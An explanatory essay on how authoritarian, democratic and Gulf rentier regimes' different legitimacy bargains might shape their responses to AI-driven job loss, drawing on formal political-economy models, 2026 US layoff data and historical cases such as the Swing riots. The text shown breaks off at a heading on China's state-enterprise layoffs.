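# How the basis of a regime's legitimacy shapes its response to AI job loss

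## What is a legitimacy bargain, and what part do jobs play in it?

A legitimacy bargain is an unwritten exchange in which people accept a government's rule in return for something it provides. Its terms tend to become clear only when one side breaks them. In China, the ruling Communist Party provides growth, work and order, and expects obedience. Elected governments offer citizens a vote, which they can use to remove the government. The monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council, or GCC (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain), share oil and gas income with their citizens and expect loyalty.

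All three exchanges involve paid work. If artificial intelligence (AI) takes over a large part of that work, governments will have to decide whom to protect and at whose expense, and their choices may depend on what they originally promised. Political scientists have written a good deal about each exchange separately, but no study has yet tested whether the differences between them predict how states respond to AI job loss.

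### What political scientists mean by legitimacy

Legitimacy has two meanings. In the normative sense, a state is legitimate if it meets some outside standard, such as free elections or respect for human rights. In the empirical sense, it is legitimate if its own people consider it legitimate. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, points out that a state can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. Comparing autocracies with democracies requires the empirical sense, because the normative one rules out most autocracies from the start.

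*The meaning and measure of state legitimacy* (Gilley, 2006), which scored 72 countries, offers a widely used empirical definition. A state is more legitimate the more its citizens treat it as rightfully holding and exercising power. Legitimacy in this sense belongs to the state, not to whoever is in office. Citizens of democracies routinely distinguish the two, and can despise a government while accepting the system that produced it. That distinction breaks down where a party or leader has captured the state. A worker in a one-party state who blames the government for unemployment has no other party to turn to, and so is likely to blame the regime itself.

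Gilley distinguishes views about legitimacy from private interests, using jobs as an example. A citizen who supports the regime because it is doing well at creating jobs is judging how it serves the public good, which is a view about legitimacy, while one who supports it "because I have a job" is expressing a private interest. By this standard, AI job loss can reduce a state's legitimacy even among people who are still employed, if they see that firms have stopped hiring their children.

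Strictly applied, the test would also exclude much of any "bargain" from legitimacy, because a bargain is partly an exchange of favors. In *The three pillars of stability*, Gerschewski (2013) defines legitimation more broadly, as the process of gaining support, which can range from active consent to mere toleration. Gerschewski borrows the political scientist David Easton's distinction between specific and diffuse support. Specific support is what people give in return for having their demands met, above all demands for economic development and physical security. Diffuse support is attachment to what the regime is or stands for, and it can come from ideology, religion, nationalism or a leader's charisma. The broader definition suits the study of bargains better, but it groups convinced supporters with people who are merely comfortable.

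### Performance and procedure

In *Politics of Legitimacy*, the sociologist Dingxin Zhao (2017) sorts the grounds of legitimacy into three pure types: ideological (the state upholds values people share), procedural (it follows recognized political processes, such as regular competitive elections) and performance-based (it delivers public goods). Zhao argues that each type leads people to expect different things of the state.

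Writing on democracies often uses a similar pair of terms, input and output legitimacy, which correspond roughly to procedure and performance. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, describes input legitimacy as "government by the people" and output legitimacy as "government for the people". The first rests on trust that government responds to what people want, and the second on trust that its policies solve their common problems. Scharpf was writing only about democracies, and held that they need both, since a strong record on one cannot fully make up for a deficit on the other.

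Research reviewed in Gerschewski's *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule* finds that autocracies rely on performance for legitimacy about as much as democracies do. The two differ more in what happens when performance fails. Voters who have lost their jobs can remove the government and keep the constitution. An autocracy that based its claim to rule on growth has no comparable way to change the government while keeping the regime. Zhao, quoted in *Performance Legitimacy*, a magazine essay on China in The Politic, calls this kind of legitimacy "intrinsically unstable" because it carries concrete promises. Citizens can check a promise of jobs against what they see on their own street, which they cannot do with a promise of national greatness.

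Scharpf also argues that people who believe their government is legitimate feel bound to comply with policies that hurt them, even when they could get away with disobeying. Without that belief, a government would either be ineffective or have to become a police state. The more a policy damages interests that people care about, the stronger the justification it needs. One of Scharpf's examples is the European drive to open monopoly services such as telecommunications and railroads to competition, which may have benefited consumers but destroyed hundreds of thousands of jobs. A government that promotes AI faces much the same problem, because the gains are spread thinly over many people while the losses fall heavily on some.

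In Gerschewski's framework, autocracies stay in power through legitimation, repression and co-optation. Repression makes opposition riskier, and co-optation ties strategically important people, such as generals and business leaders, to the ruling elite. All three usually need a constant supply of money and power from outside. Gerschewski compares the regime to a plate spinner who has to keep every plate moving. *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule* adds that a regime's budget is limited and its aims conflict, because repressing popular discontent risks losing legitimacy and favoring some elites may alienate others.

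### Three bargains

The first exchange is the authoritarian bargain, in which citizens give up political rights for economic security. In *The Logic of Authoritarian Bargains*, Olofsgård, Desai and Yousef (2009) describe it as an implicit trade of political influence for public spending. They define spending broadly to include subsidies, protections and regulations that keep employment higher than it would otherwise be. They built a formal model and tested some of its implications on 80 non-democratic states between 1975 and 1999. The results generally fitted the model, though the bargain tended to break down in military and highly repressive dictatorships.

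In China and other autocracies without large resource income, the money for the benefits the regime promises has to come mostly from the domestic economy, and so largely from the work of the people who receive them. Large-scale job loss would therefore strain both the promise and the state's ability to keep it, unless the state found a way to tax the income AI generates.

Citizens of an autocracy have few safe ways to show that the regime has broken its promise. In Tunisia and Egypt, people had long accepted authoritarian rule in return for tolerable economic results, and they protested in the Arab Spring once they grew disillusioned. In Mexico, voters kept the ruling party in power for decades, until a younger generation with no memory of economic stability voted it out in 2000. Gerschewski, who gives both cases, describes them as illustrations, not systematic evidence. Protest is also a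 poor measure of whether the bargain is holding, because it depends on people being able to protest. Olofsgård and colleagues add that citizens under repression feign support even as they conspire, so the ruler cannot tell how secure the regime is, a problem known as the dictator's dilemma.

In a democracy, the central promise is that people can choose and remove those who govern them. Taxpayers fund whatever economic protection comes with it. Discontent is easier to see here because it appears in election results, turnout and the rise of parties that attack the system. In *Capitalist Disruptions and the Democratic Retreat*, Ozturk interprets recent populism using the economic historian Karl Polanyi's idea of a "double movement", in which markets expand until they damage society, and society then demands protection. Ozturk notes that in the early 20th century this demand produced both fascism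 and Roosevelt's New Deal. Voters who feel abandoned may thus turn against the government of the day, or against the courts, the press and democratic procedures themselves.

The third exchange is found in the rentier state, which lives mainly on rents from abroad and distributes them instead of taxing its citizens. Rent here means income from owning a scarce asset, such as oil, rather than from the population's work. Migration Information Source's *As the Gulf Region Seeks a Pivot* describes how Gulf rulers secured allegiance partly by guaranteeing citizens an income, especially through well-paid government jobs, along with state services and subsidies. Foreign buyers of oil and gas supply most of the money. Foreign workers also support the arrangement by doing much of the private sector's work for modest pay, though they have no share in it. The six Gulf countries have about 30 million foreign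 nationals, who make up more than half of all residents.

A broken promise is harder to describe in the Gulf. The region's policymakers evidently worry about one, since they have looked for other sources of revenue partly because taxation might harm citizens' allegiance. Otherwise, Gulf citizens are in much the same position as the subjects of other autocracies. The Gulf monarchies differ from China in where their money comes from and how many residents are not part of the bargain.

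Real regimes also mix the types. According to Gerschewski, after China's Communist Party crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, it rebuilt its standing through nationalism and ideology as well as growth. Voters in democracies often judge governments on the economy. Ozturk goes further, arguing that the United States, the European Union and China are growing more alike as democracies take on illiberal habits and autocracies use markets. Even if this is only partly right, the three bargains are simplifications, more useful for working out what to expect than for labeling any particular country.

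### What a job provides besides a wage

A job most obviously provides income, which a government with enough money can replace. It also provides two things that are harder to replace.

Jobs give citizens status. According to Migration Information Source, Gulf citizenship brings social distinction as well as material privileges. Work is one place where that distinction shows. In 2012, Saudi men earned on average two to seven times as much as foreign men in the same occupational category. More recent rules reserve private-sector positions for nationals, which makes those jobs an entitlement of citizenship. A cash payment equal to the wage would not give citizens the same status.

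Jobs also help a regime keep order. Gerschewski describes a type of autocracy that survives by keeping people out of politics, offering them material well-being and internal security so that they stay satisfied and passive. East Germany had something like this for a time. Its apolitical middle class, whose lives centered on family and colleagues, accepted the regime until the gap between official claims and daily life grew too wide. Employment also gives the state leverage over people. Gerschewski lists denying someone certain jobs or a place in education among the milder forms of repression, and the threat of denying jobs weakens when there are few left.

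Paying people who lose their work seems likely to repair only part of the damage to a legitimacy bargain. This is an inference from older cases, and nobody has yet been able to observe it with large-scale job loss from AI.

### How much work AI had displaced by the end of 2026

In the United States, which has the most detailed figures, the unemployment rate fell to 4% in November 2026, according to Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). It fell because people left the labor force, and people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that about 178,000 people left that month and that employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000. Rainey quotes one economist who saw a country close to full employment and short of workers, and another who saw one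 stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the most-cited count of AI layoffs, by economists at the bank Goldman Sachs. They found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or roughly 5,000 a month. Because the count includes only announced cuts, it leaves out hiring freezes, posts that never get advertised and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman also modeled the net effect and estimated a drag of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. The bank sees job losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. It also estimates that construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, but that work ends when the buildings are finished, and few graphic designers are likely to be hired for it.

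The harm differs by age. A Stanford study cited in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. These young people mostly struggle to get hired. Among workers who have lost a job, those aged 35 and over are hurt most, and finding a new job takes about five weeks longer, according to a Goldman analysis covered in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

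It is hard to say which job losses AI caused, partly because companies choose the reasons they give, and the choice can change quickly. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total. In October it recorded 1,265, a drop that a decline in AI's capabilities can't explain. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI equipment without any software taking over their tasks, and whether that counts as displacement by AI is partly a question of definition. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, warns against attributing the layoffs to automation alone. And a job that a firm never created leaves no record, so economists have to estimate how many people the firm would have hired without AI.

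The Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found in decades of data that automation displaces few workers while the economy is healthy and many more when it slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady in expansions and dropped in recessions without recovering afterwards. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Briggs's forecast that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of American workers, or about 15 million people. By comparison, the 208,000 layoffs counted so far amount to about one worker in 800. If Briggs is right about the timing, most of the losses would arrive in a downturn, when a government with falling tax revenue can least afford to keep its promises and the losses are easy to blame on the recession.

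All these numbers describe one rich democracy, and we cannot simply apply them to China or the Gulf. China has its own unemployment statistics, which have their own problems. In the Gulf, a foreigner's right to stay has traditionally depended on a sponsor, usually the employer, so a foreigner who loses a job may leave the country instead of joining the unemployed.

### Five ways a government can respond

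Governments facing job loss of this kind have five main responses open to them:

- Steering is slowing, limiting or redirecting the use of a technology to protect jobs. A city that capped the number of driverless taxis to protect human drivers would be steering.
- Absorption is placing people who would otherwise be unemployed in public or state-directed jobs. Gulf governments did this for decades by putting young nationals on the state payroll, often in work that produced little.
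- Compensation is paying or retraining people who lose work. Unemployment insurance for a laid-off customer service agent is the standard case.
- Cost-shifting is arranging for the loss to fall on people outside the bargain. In 2017 Saudi Arabia quadrupled the fees it charged foreign residents and their dependents, which forced many families to leave.
- Repression is using or threatening sanctions against those who object, as when police break up a demonstration by dismissed workers.

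Governments often combine these responses, and one policy can serve two purposes. Saudi Arabia's Nitaqat program, launched in 2011, imposes nationalization quotas, which require a set share of a firm's employees to be citizens. The quotas find work for Saudis and shift job losses onto foreigners. A government can also do nothing. That may be a common choice when losses are as small as those counted so far, and an observer could infer little from it about what the same government would do in a real crisis.

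The table sets out what each bargain would lead one to expect. Its entries are hypotheses derived from the theory above, not findings.

| Bargain | Expected first response | Expected if that is not enough | What would count against the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and work for obedience (China and other autocracies without large resource income) | Steering and absorption, before discontent spreads | Repression, with more appeal to nationalism or ideology | The state allows open mass layoffs and relies on cash benefits |
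| Elections for consent (democracies) | Compensation, mostly after voters have felt the loss | Steering, for groups that are organized or can swing elections | Governments restrict AI to save jobs before there is any pressure from voters |
| Shared oil income for loyalty (Gulf monarchies) | Cost-shifting onto foreign workers and absorption of citizens | Compensation out of rents, then repression | Citizens lose work as fast as foreigners do, and the state does not make up the loss |

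The reasoning behind the first row is that a regime that promised work, and can't easily find out how angry people are, has reason to act early. Elected governments get better information, and the political system can survive when voters punish them, so they can wait. Gulf rulers have an option that the others mostly lack, because more than half of the people living under them were never part of the bargain. Even if countries' responses matched the table perfectly, that would not prove that the basis of legitimacy explains them, because the three groups also differ in wealth, existing welfare systems and kinds of work, any of which could produce the same pattern.

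## How does a ruler weigh transfers, rights and repression when jobs disappear?

A ruler whose citizens lose their jobs can pay them, give them more say over policy, or make rebellion more dangerous. Each option has a downside for the ruler, and economists have modeled how rulers look for the mixture that hurts them least. None of these models is about AI, but they show what has to be true before job loss endangers a regime.

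### The authoritarian bargain as a model

The model by Olofsgård and colleagues has two players, a ruler and a representative citizen who stands for *N* citizens with identical preferences. Whoever rules controls an income, *R*, called "rents". The term covers any income that comes with holding power, not just oil money.

The ruler makes two decisions at once. One is how much of *R* to pass on to citizens as transfers, *S*. The other is policy, *x*, which the model reduces to a point on a line. The ruler's favorite policy is x∗_d and the citizens' favorite is x∗_c. Moving *x* toward the citizens' favorite stands for giving them political influence. The ruler's satisfaction is

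u_d(R − S) + v_d(x | x∗_d)

where u_d is the value of the money the ruler keeps and v_d is the value of the policy, which equals 1 when the ruler gets exactly x∗_d. A citizen who accepts the bargain gets

u_c(S/N) + v_c(x | x∗_c)

which is the value of one citizen's share of the transfers plus the value of the policy, again equal to 1 at the citizens' favorite.

The alternative is an uprising, which succeeds with probability *p*. If it succeeds, citizens divide all of *R* among themselves and set the policy they like best. If it fails, the ruler pays them nothing and imposes x∗_d. The citizen therefore accepts the bargain only if

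u_c(S/N) + v_c(x | x∗_c) ≥ p[u_c(R/N) + 1] + (1 − p)v_c(x∗_d | x∗_c)

The left side is what citizens get under the ruler, and the right side is what they would get on average from a revolt. The ruler picks the combination of *S* and *x* that meets this condition at the lowest cost, and so gives citizens just enough to keep them from rebelling.

Three predictions follow. Higher rents increase transfers, because revolt is more attractive when there is more to seize, and because each extra dollar matters less to a ruler who already has many. Political influence could rise or fall, since the ruler has to offer more overall but prefers to offer money. A larger number of citizens has roughly the opposite effect, and transfers fall because the same spending buys less loyalty per head. If an uprising becomes more likely to succeed, the ruler has to offer more money and more political influence.

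### The test on 80 non-democratic states

Olofsgård and colleagues tested these predictions using proxies. They used public spending per person on health, education and welfare for transfers, and the Polity index, a rating of how democratic a country is, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for political influence. They used non-tax revenue per person for rents, the share of the population in the labor force for the number of citizens, and an index of revolutions, ethnic wars and similar crises for the chance of a successful uprising.

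The study uses 828 yearly observations from 1975 to 1999. It jointly estimates one equation for spending and one for rights, because a ruler chooses both at once and a shock to one may affect the other. It also controls for income per person, military spending, region and period. All six estimates in the table are statistically significant at the 1% level.

| Change | Prediction for transfers | Prediction for influence | Estimate for welfare spending | Estimate for political rights |
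|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rents | Up | Either way | +0.2063 | −0.0125 |
| More citizens | Down | Either way | −0.4742 | +0.2392 |
| Uprising more likely to succeed | Up | Up | −0.0614 | +0.0205 |

The variables are in logarithms, so a doubling of non-tax revenue is associated with about 15% more welfare spending and a fall in political rights of only about 1% of the scale. Higher non-tax revenue is also associated with a larger public wage bill, which is consistent with the idea that rulers use rents to give people state jobs.

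The third row contradicts the model, which predicts that less stable regimes will spend more on welfare. They spent less, possibly because a state in the middle of a civil war has little money to hand out. If so, the model may fail in the kind of crisis where a ruler most needs the bargain.

The evidence linking rents to rights is also weaker when Olofsgård and colleagues compare each country with its own past instead of with other countries. Higher rents still went with more welfare spending, but the effect on rights was no longer statistically significant. They caution that this method has trouble with variables that change slowly. Still, the comparison over time is the relevant one for predicting what a government will do when its circumstances change.

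The study also does not measure job loss. Its labor variable counts employed and unemployed people together, so a wave of layoffs would leave it unchanged unless people stopped looking for work. The data are also limited for some of the countries of most interest here, covering China only from 1991 to 1999 and omitting Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

*Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?* (Chu, Williamson and Yeung, 2025) tested a more basic assumption, that people will trade political rights for money. It asked people in six countries to choose between pairs of imaginary countries that differed in ten ways, including elections, wealth and safety. Most respondents would not give up free and fair elections for personal or national wealth, but they would to avoid living in a very dangerous country. They gave up civil liberties and checks on leaders more readily than elections.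 An earlier study that the paper cites found that people preferred a country without free elections only if living there at least tripled their income.

In a similar American experiment, Nisbet and Mortenson found instead that financial interests outweighed democratic norms (Northwestern University, 2026). The results may differ partly because democratic norms include more than elections. Choosing an imaginary country to live in is also very different from deciding whether to rebel against a real government. But if Chu and colleagues are right, cash is an expensive substitute for rights, and a ruler may do better by promising order.

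### Why citizens may turn down the money

The model describes a single deal, but real rulers have to keep paying. Citizens know that a ruler who pays while threatened may stop once the threat has passed. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) uses this commitment problem to explain why elites gave poor people the vote. A vote is worth more than a payment because it lets people set taxes in later years, even if they can no longer threaten the ruler.

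*The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine, 2024) uses a simple model in which society's total income is 1 in each period. Citizens can threaten revolt in any given period with probability *r*, and they value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. The most a ruler can offer through temporary payments is all income in periods when citizens can threaten revolt and none in other periods. For citizens deciding in a period when they can revolt, this offer is worth an average of 1 − δ(1 − r) per period. A revolt is worth p(1 − μ), where μ is the share of income that fighting destroys.

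As an illustration, if δ is 0.9, a revolt has an even chance of success and fighting destroys a fifth of income, then a revolt is worth 0.4. If threats are rare, with *r* at 0.1, a promise of the most generous temporary payments is worth only 0.19, and citizens will refuse it. If *r* is 0.6, the same promise is worth 0.64 and they can accept. Citizens who can frequently threaten the ruler have less need of the vote, because the ruler has to keep paying them anyway.

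Acemoglu and Robinson see this pattern in the 19th century. Germany had the most developed socialist party in Europe, and its rulers built a welfare state without giving up control. In Britain, where workers were less organized, the elite extended the vote. Prime Minister Earl Grey said in 1831 that his reform aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Another reform, passed in 1867 after a sharp economic downturn and riots in London's Hyde Park, increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Historians have other explanations for these reforms, including changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class. Acemoglu and Robinson accept these probably all contributed, but regard the threat of revolution as the main cause.

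Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) corrected the paper's formal result, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction. Later models, including Paine's, keep the basic commitment problem.

It is unclear whether AI would make threats to a ruler more or less frequent. Long-term unemployment could leave many people with a lasting grievance and plenty of time, which would sustain the threat and make promises of cash more believable. But workers also threaten rulers by striking, and strikes have little force once machines do the work. People who expect to lose that power would have good reason to ask for rights, or something else they could keep, while they can still strike.

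Rulers can give people assets that are harder to take back than a monthly payment. Land is one example, and shares in AI companies might be another, depending on how well the law protects their owners. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) describes how South Korea redistributed half of its agricultural land in a 1949 reform, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, partly to limit rural unrest. Neither became a democracy until much later. Rulers can also make concessions that cost the treasury little. *Dictatorship, Democratization, and Trade Policy* argues that British and Prussian elites used trade policy to delay democratization in the 19th century. Protecting jobs from automation would be a comparable concession.

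Rights solve the commitment problem only if the ruler cannot withdraw them. Olofsgård and colleagues note that autocrats who open up politics during a downturn often reverse course when revenue recovers, and they cite Russia in the mid-1990s as a case of partial opening. Paine points out that sharing power also strengthens the opposition, because a rival who controls a ministry or an army unit is better placed to seize the rest of the state. The opposition cannot credibly promise not to use that strength, so a ruler may refuse to share power even when refusing is likely to cause a revolt.

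Olofsgård and colleagues treat the state's capacity to repress as fixed, so in their model the ruler cannot choose to spend more on police and less on welfare. In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2001 model, the rich can hire an army at a cost of *M* each, and they do so if *M* is less than democracy would take from them in taxes. This makes repression most likely in very unequal societies, where the rich have the most to lose. In fairly equal societies, modest transfers are enough to prevent unrest, and the rich extend the vote mainly at levels of inequality between these two. If AI shifted income from wages to profits, it would increase inequality and, by this logic, make repression more attractive. However, the model assumes that repression works.

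### A worked example

The authoritarian-bargain model has no labor market, so applying it to job loss requires adding wages. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real country.

Suppose a state is funded by taxes, and each worker earns 100 and pays 20% in tax. When 95% of citizens are employed, take-home pay averages 76 per citizen and the state collects 19 per citizen. If AI then cuts employment to 80%, those figures fall to 64 and 16. Suppose also that citizens value a revolt at 74, after allowing for the risk of failure. They were better off obeying when take-home pay averaged 76, but now the ruler has to make up a shortfall of 10 per citizen.

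In a rentier state where workers earn 80 untaxed and the government receives 19 per citizen from oil, job losses open the same gap, but the oil money keeps coming in.

| Per citizen | Tax-funded state, before | Tax-funded state, after | Rentier state, before | Rentier state, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average take-home pay | 76 | 64 | 76 | 64 |
| Value of revolt | 74 | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| Transfer needed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
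| State revenue | 19 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| Left after the transfer | 19 | 6 | 19 | 9 |

Both rulers have enough revenue to cover the payment before other spending. But if the army and the administration cost 8 per citizen, the tax-funded state ends up 2 short, while the rentier state has 1 left over. That advantage of 3 per citizen is not huge, and most of the strain in both states comes from citizens' lost wages.

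A ruler who is short of money could offer citizens political influence to make up for smaller transfers. In a 2007 working paper that used a different model, Olofsgård and colleagues reasoned that a fiscal crisis leads autocrats to extend rights while cutting benefits. The commitment problem suggests that citizens might demand rights even from a ruler who could pay for benefits.

The value of revolt stays at 74 when jobs disappear only if citizens believe a new government would restore their income, for instance by banning the software or seizing the profits. If they thought the work would be gone under any government, revolt would become less attractive too, and the gap would shrink. In the tax-funded state, rebels who win also take over revenue that has fallen by 3. With an even chance of success, this makes revolt worth 1.5 less, so the ruler needs to find only 8.5.

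Acemoglu and Robinson's 2001 model suggests that job loss makes revolt more tempting. Fighting disrupts the economy, and people who earn little lose less from the disruption, which is why the model predicts more unrest in recessions. Someone who has lost a job to AI also has less to lose. But a recession reduces the output there is to fight over, whereas AI could increase it even as it reduces employment.

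### Taxing the profits from AI

So far the example has treated the lost wages as if they had vanished. If AI does the work instead, the 15 per citizen that people earned before tax may go to the owners of the technology. If we assume for simplicity that running the AI costs nothing, a 20% tax on these profits would raise 3 and bring revenue back to 19, putting the tax-funded state level with the rentier state.

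It would not return the ruler to the original position. To pay citizens 10 and still have 19 left, the ruler would need to raise 13 from profits of 15, a tax rate of about 87%. If AI produced twice as much as the workers it replaced, profits would be 30 and the necessary rate would fall to about 43%. How much AI adds to the economy may therefore matter more to the bargain than how many jobs it removes.

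Owners may also be able to avoid the tax by moving capital into less productive activities that the state cannot tax, as people can in Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model. If such an activity returned 70 where the taxed one returned 100, owners would move once the tax rate passed 30%. That limit would cap revenue from the example's AI profits of 15 at 4.5. A country that rents its AI from a foreign company might collect still less, because the profits arise abroad.

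If a ruler succeeds in taxing AI profits, taking over the state becomes more rewarding. Suppose AI profits brought in an extra 6 per citizen and a revolt had an even chance of success. The expected gain from revolting would rise by 3 per citizen, so the ruler would have to pass on half of the windfall to stay as safe as before. The ruler could spend the other half on more police or use it to reduce the need to offer political influence. AI revenue is compared to oil revenue for this reason, though the evidence that oil harms democracy is disputed.

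### What elections change

An autocrat only has to give people a better life than they could expect from a revolt, which is dangerous and may fail. Voters can switch to the opposition party with almost no effort or risk, so an elected government has to do better than that party would.

Suppose job losses leave citizens with 64, as before, but revolt is worth only 50 to them. An autocrat would be quite safe, but an elected government would lose office if a rival credibly promised 68. Discontent therefore drives an elected government from office long before it endangers the regime. The regime is at risk only if voters conclude that no party will do better and that they would gain by abandoning the system.

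Elections also ease the commitment problem, because the people who want the transfers can keep voting for them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's models, the poor are a majority and set the tax rate. The rich may then back a coup if taxes get too high, as happened in several Latin American countries. Acemoglu and Robinson consider this risk unimportant in established rich democracies. But the rich can also limit what a democracy does without overthrowing it. In another Acemoglu and Robinson model, of "captured democracy", citizens gain the vote but economic institutions continue to favor the elite.

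Olofsgård and colleagues also ran their equations on democracies, where higher non-tax revenue again went with more welfare spending but had no significant effect on political rights. This is roughly what one would expect if elected governments use money to win support but are not free to trade voting rights for it.

### What the model leaves out

Assuming that all citizens are alike obscures who bears the loss. In the worked example, people who still have jobs take home 80, as before, which is more than the 74 that a revolt is worth. The 20% without work bear the whole shortfall. If the transfer of 10 per citizen went only to them, each would receive 50, but a ruler who thought they could not rebel alone might pay much less. In a democracy they would be a fifth of the electorate, too few to win an election unless some employed voters feared losing their jobs too. Losses confined to one occupation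 or age group may therefore lead to very little compensation under either system, unless the group is well organized or has powerful allies.

The model also leaves out the elite, although Olofsgård and colleagues acknowledge that rulers try to direct benefits to the groups that matter most for their survival. The owners of AI companies might become such a group. If they did, the tax on their profits that closes the gap in the example could be the policy the ruler is least able to adopt.

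The model also assumes, unrealistically, that the ruler knows how likely a revolt is to succeed and that citizens know how much money the state has. Real autocrats face the dictator's dilemma, in which people hide their discontent out of fear, and if they underestimate the danger they will pay too little to prevent a revolt. Citizens have to decide whom to blame for lost jobs, and a government can encourage them to blame a recession, foreign companies or immigrants. If enough people believe it, the expected value of a revolt falls without the ruler paying anyone.

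Finally, the model counts a dollar from the state as equal to a dollar from an employer, which leaves out the status that comes with a job. If that status were worth 5 per citizen in the worked example, the ruler would need 15 instead of 10, nearly all of the tax-funded state's revenue of 16. It might then be cheaper to keep people in jobs that produce little.

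## How did governments handle earlier waves of job loss?

Before the Industrial Revolution, many European rulers protected unproductive jobs by letting craft guilds keep out machines that threatened their members. Later governments more often let the jobs disappear and then dealt with the workers who lost them. England did this in the early 19th century, China in the late 1990s and again after 2016, and the United States and Sweden as their manufacturing declined.

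Each of these governments had to decide how much to do for people whose work had lost its value, though AI played no part and machines were the main cause only in England. Their decisions depended partly on what those people could threaten and what it would cost to satisfy them.

### England before mass suffrage

The economic historian Carl-Benedikt Frey argues that rulers blocked machines as long as they feared unrest more than they valued growth. *Automation a boon or bane for workers*, the think tank FEPS's review of Frey's book *The Technology Trap*, says the ruling class usually sided with workers and banned technology that might replace them. As late as the early 19th century, Emperor Francis I of Austria blocked new factories in Vienna and banned imports of new technology. British rulers had stopped siding with workers by then because, in Frey's account, rivalry with other states had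 made falling behind more dangerous than angering workers.

Frey (2019), in *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt*, notes that British output per worker grew by 46% between 1770 and 1840 while average real wages stagnated. In 1811 textile workers in Nottinghamshire began smashing the wide knitting frames that employers were using to replace skilled labor and cut wages. They called themselves followers of Ned Ludd, a mythical leader, and the movement spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the following year. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* records that Luddites also petitioned, held public protests and wrote to officials. The state sent troops and made machine breaking a capital crime, and 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813.

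Historians disagree about what the Luddites wanted. *The Technology Trap*, another review of Frey's book, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, objects that Frey presents them as enemies of machinery. It cites the scholar Kevin Binfield's argument that technology itself was not their target. If Binfield is right, the government could have offered them something short of a ban on machinery, such as wage protection.

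The Captain Swing riots, named after the fictitious signature on many threatening letters, were much larger. They began in Kent in August 1830, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties. The rioters were mostly landless farm laborers. Threshing grain by hand had provided up to half of their winter income, and a horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much.

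In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, added those listed in agricultural surveys, and compared the results with the record of riots in 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in those that had one.

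That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore also used soil type, which affected where machines spread but had no obvious connection with how angry laborers were. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, and English farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. By this estimate, each additional machine led to about 6.5 more riots between 1830 and 1832, compared with fewer than 0.4 in the simpler analysis.

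The larger figure probably overstates the effect of a single machine. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had a published advertisement mentioning one, so each machine in the data may represent several that were never advertised. If newspaper advertisements generally omitted eight out of nine machines, the effect per real machine would be closer to 0.7 riots. The direction of the effect is more certain, because parishes with soil suited to wheat had not been more prone to unrest before 1830.

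The link between machines and riots was much weaker where laborers had other work nearby. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, it was a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landlords had enclosed common land, which had given laborers somewhere to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth regard both results as suggestive because they could not apply the soil method to the smaller samples.

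The laborers had no vote or union, but they could burn a farmer's haystacks. England already had a welfare system, the Poor Laws, though it was under growing strain. The state responded to the riots mainly by sending the army. Bristol Radical History Group's *Tolpuddle and Swing* counts nearly 2,000 trials, which led to 252 death sentences and 19 executions. Courts imprisoned another 644 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé conservatively estimated the damage at around £120,000 in the money of the time.

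The riots may also have contributed to political reform. *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) compares the general elections before and after the riots peaked. The share of English seats held by the reforming Whigs and Radicals rose from 43% in 1830 to 57% in 1831, and rose more in constituencies with more riots within 10 kilometers. In the paper's most cautious estimate, the riots account for about half of the increase. This supports Acemoglu and Robinson's view that elites extend the vote to avoid revolution.

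However, the Great Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to more property holders but not to the farm laborers who had rioted, and both main parties supported putting the riots down by force. It is also unclear how much the violence influenced politicians. *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) examines the Commons vote of March 1831, which the reform bill survived by 302 to 301, and finds that violent unrest in towns had some influence on members of Parliament and rural unrest had none.

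The laborers may have had more success against the machines. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini 2017), an earlier version of the threshing study, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas that had seen riots. The abstract of the 2020 article does not repeat this claim. If it is correct, the riots influenced the course of technology to some extent, which the government had refused to do.

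### China's state-enterprise layoffs

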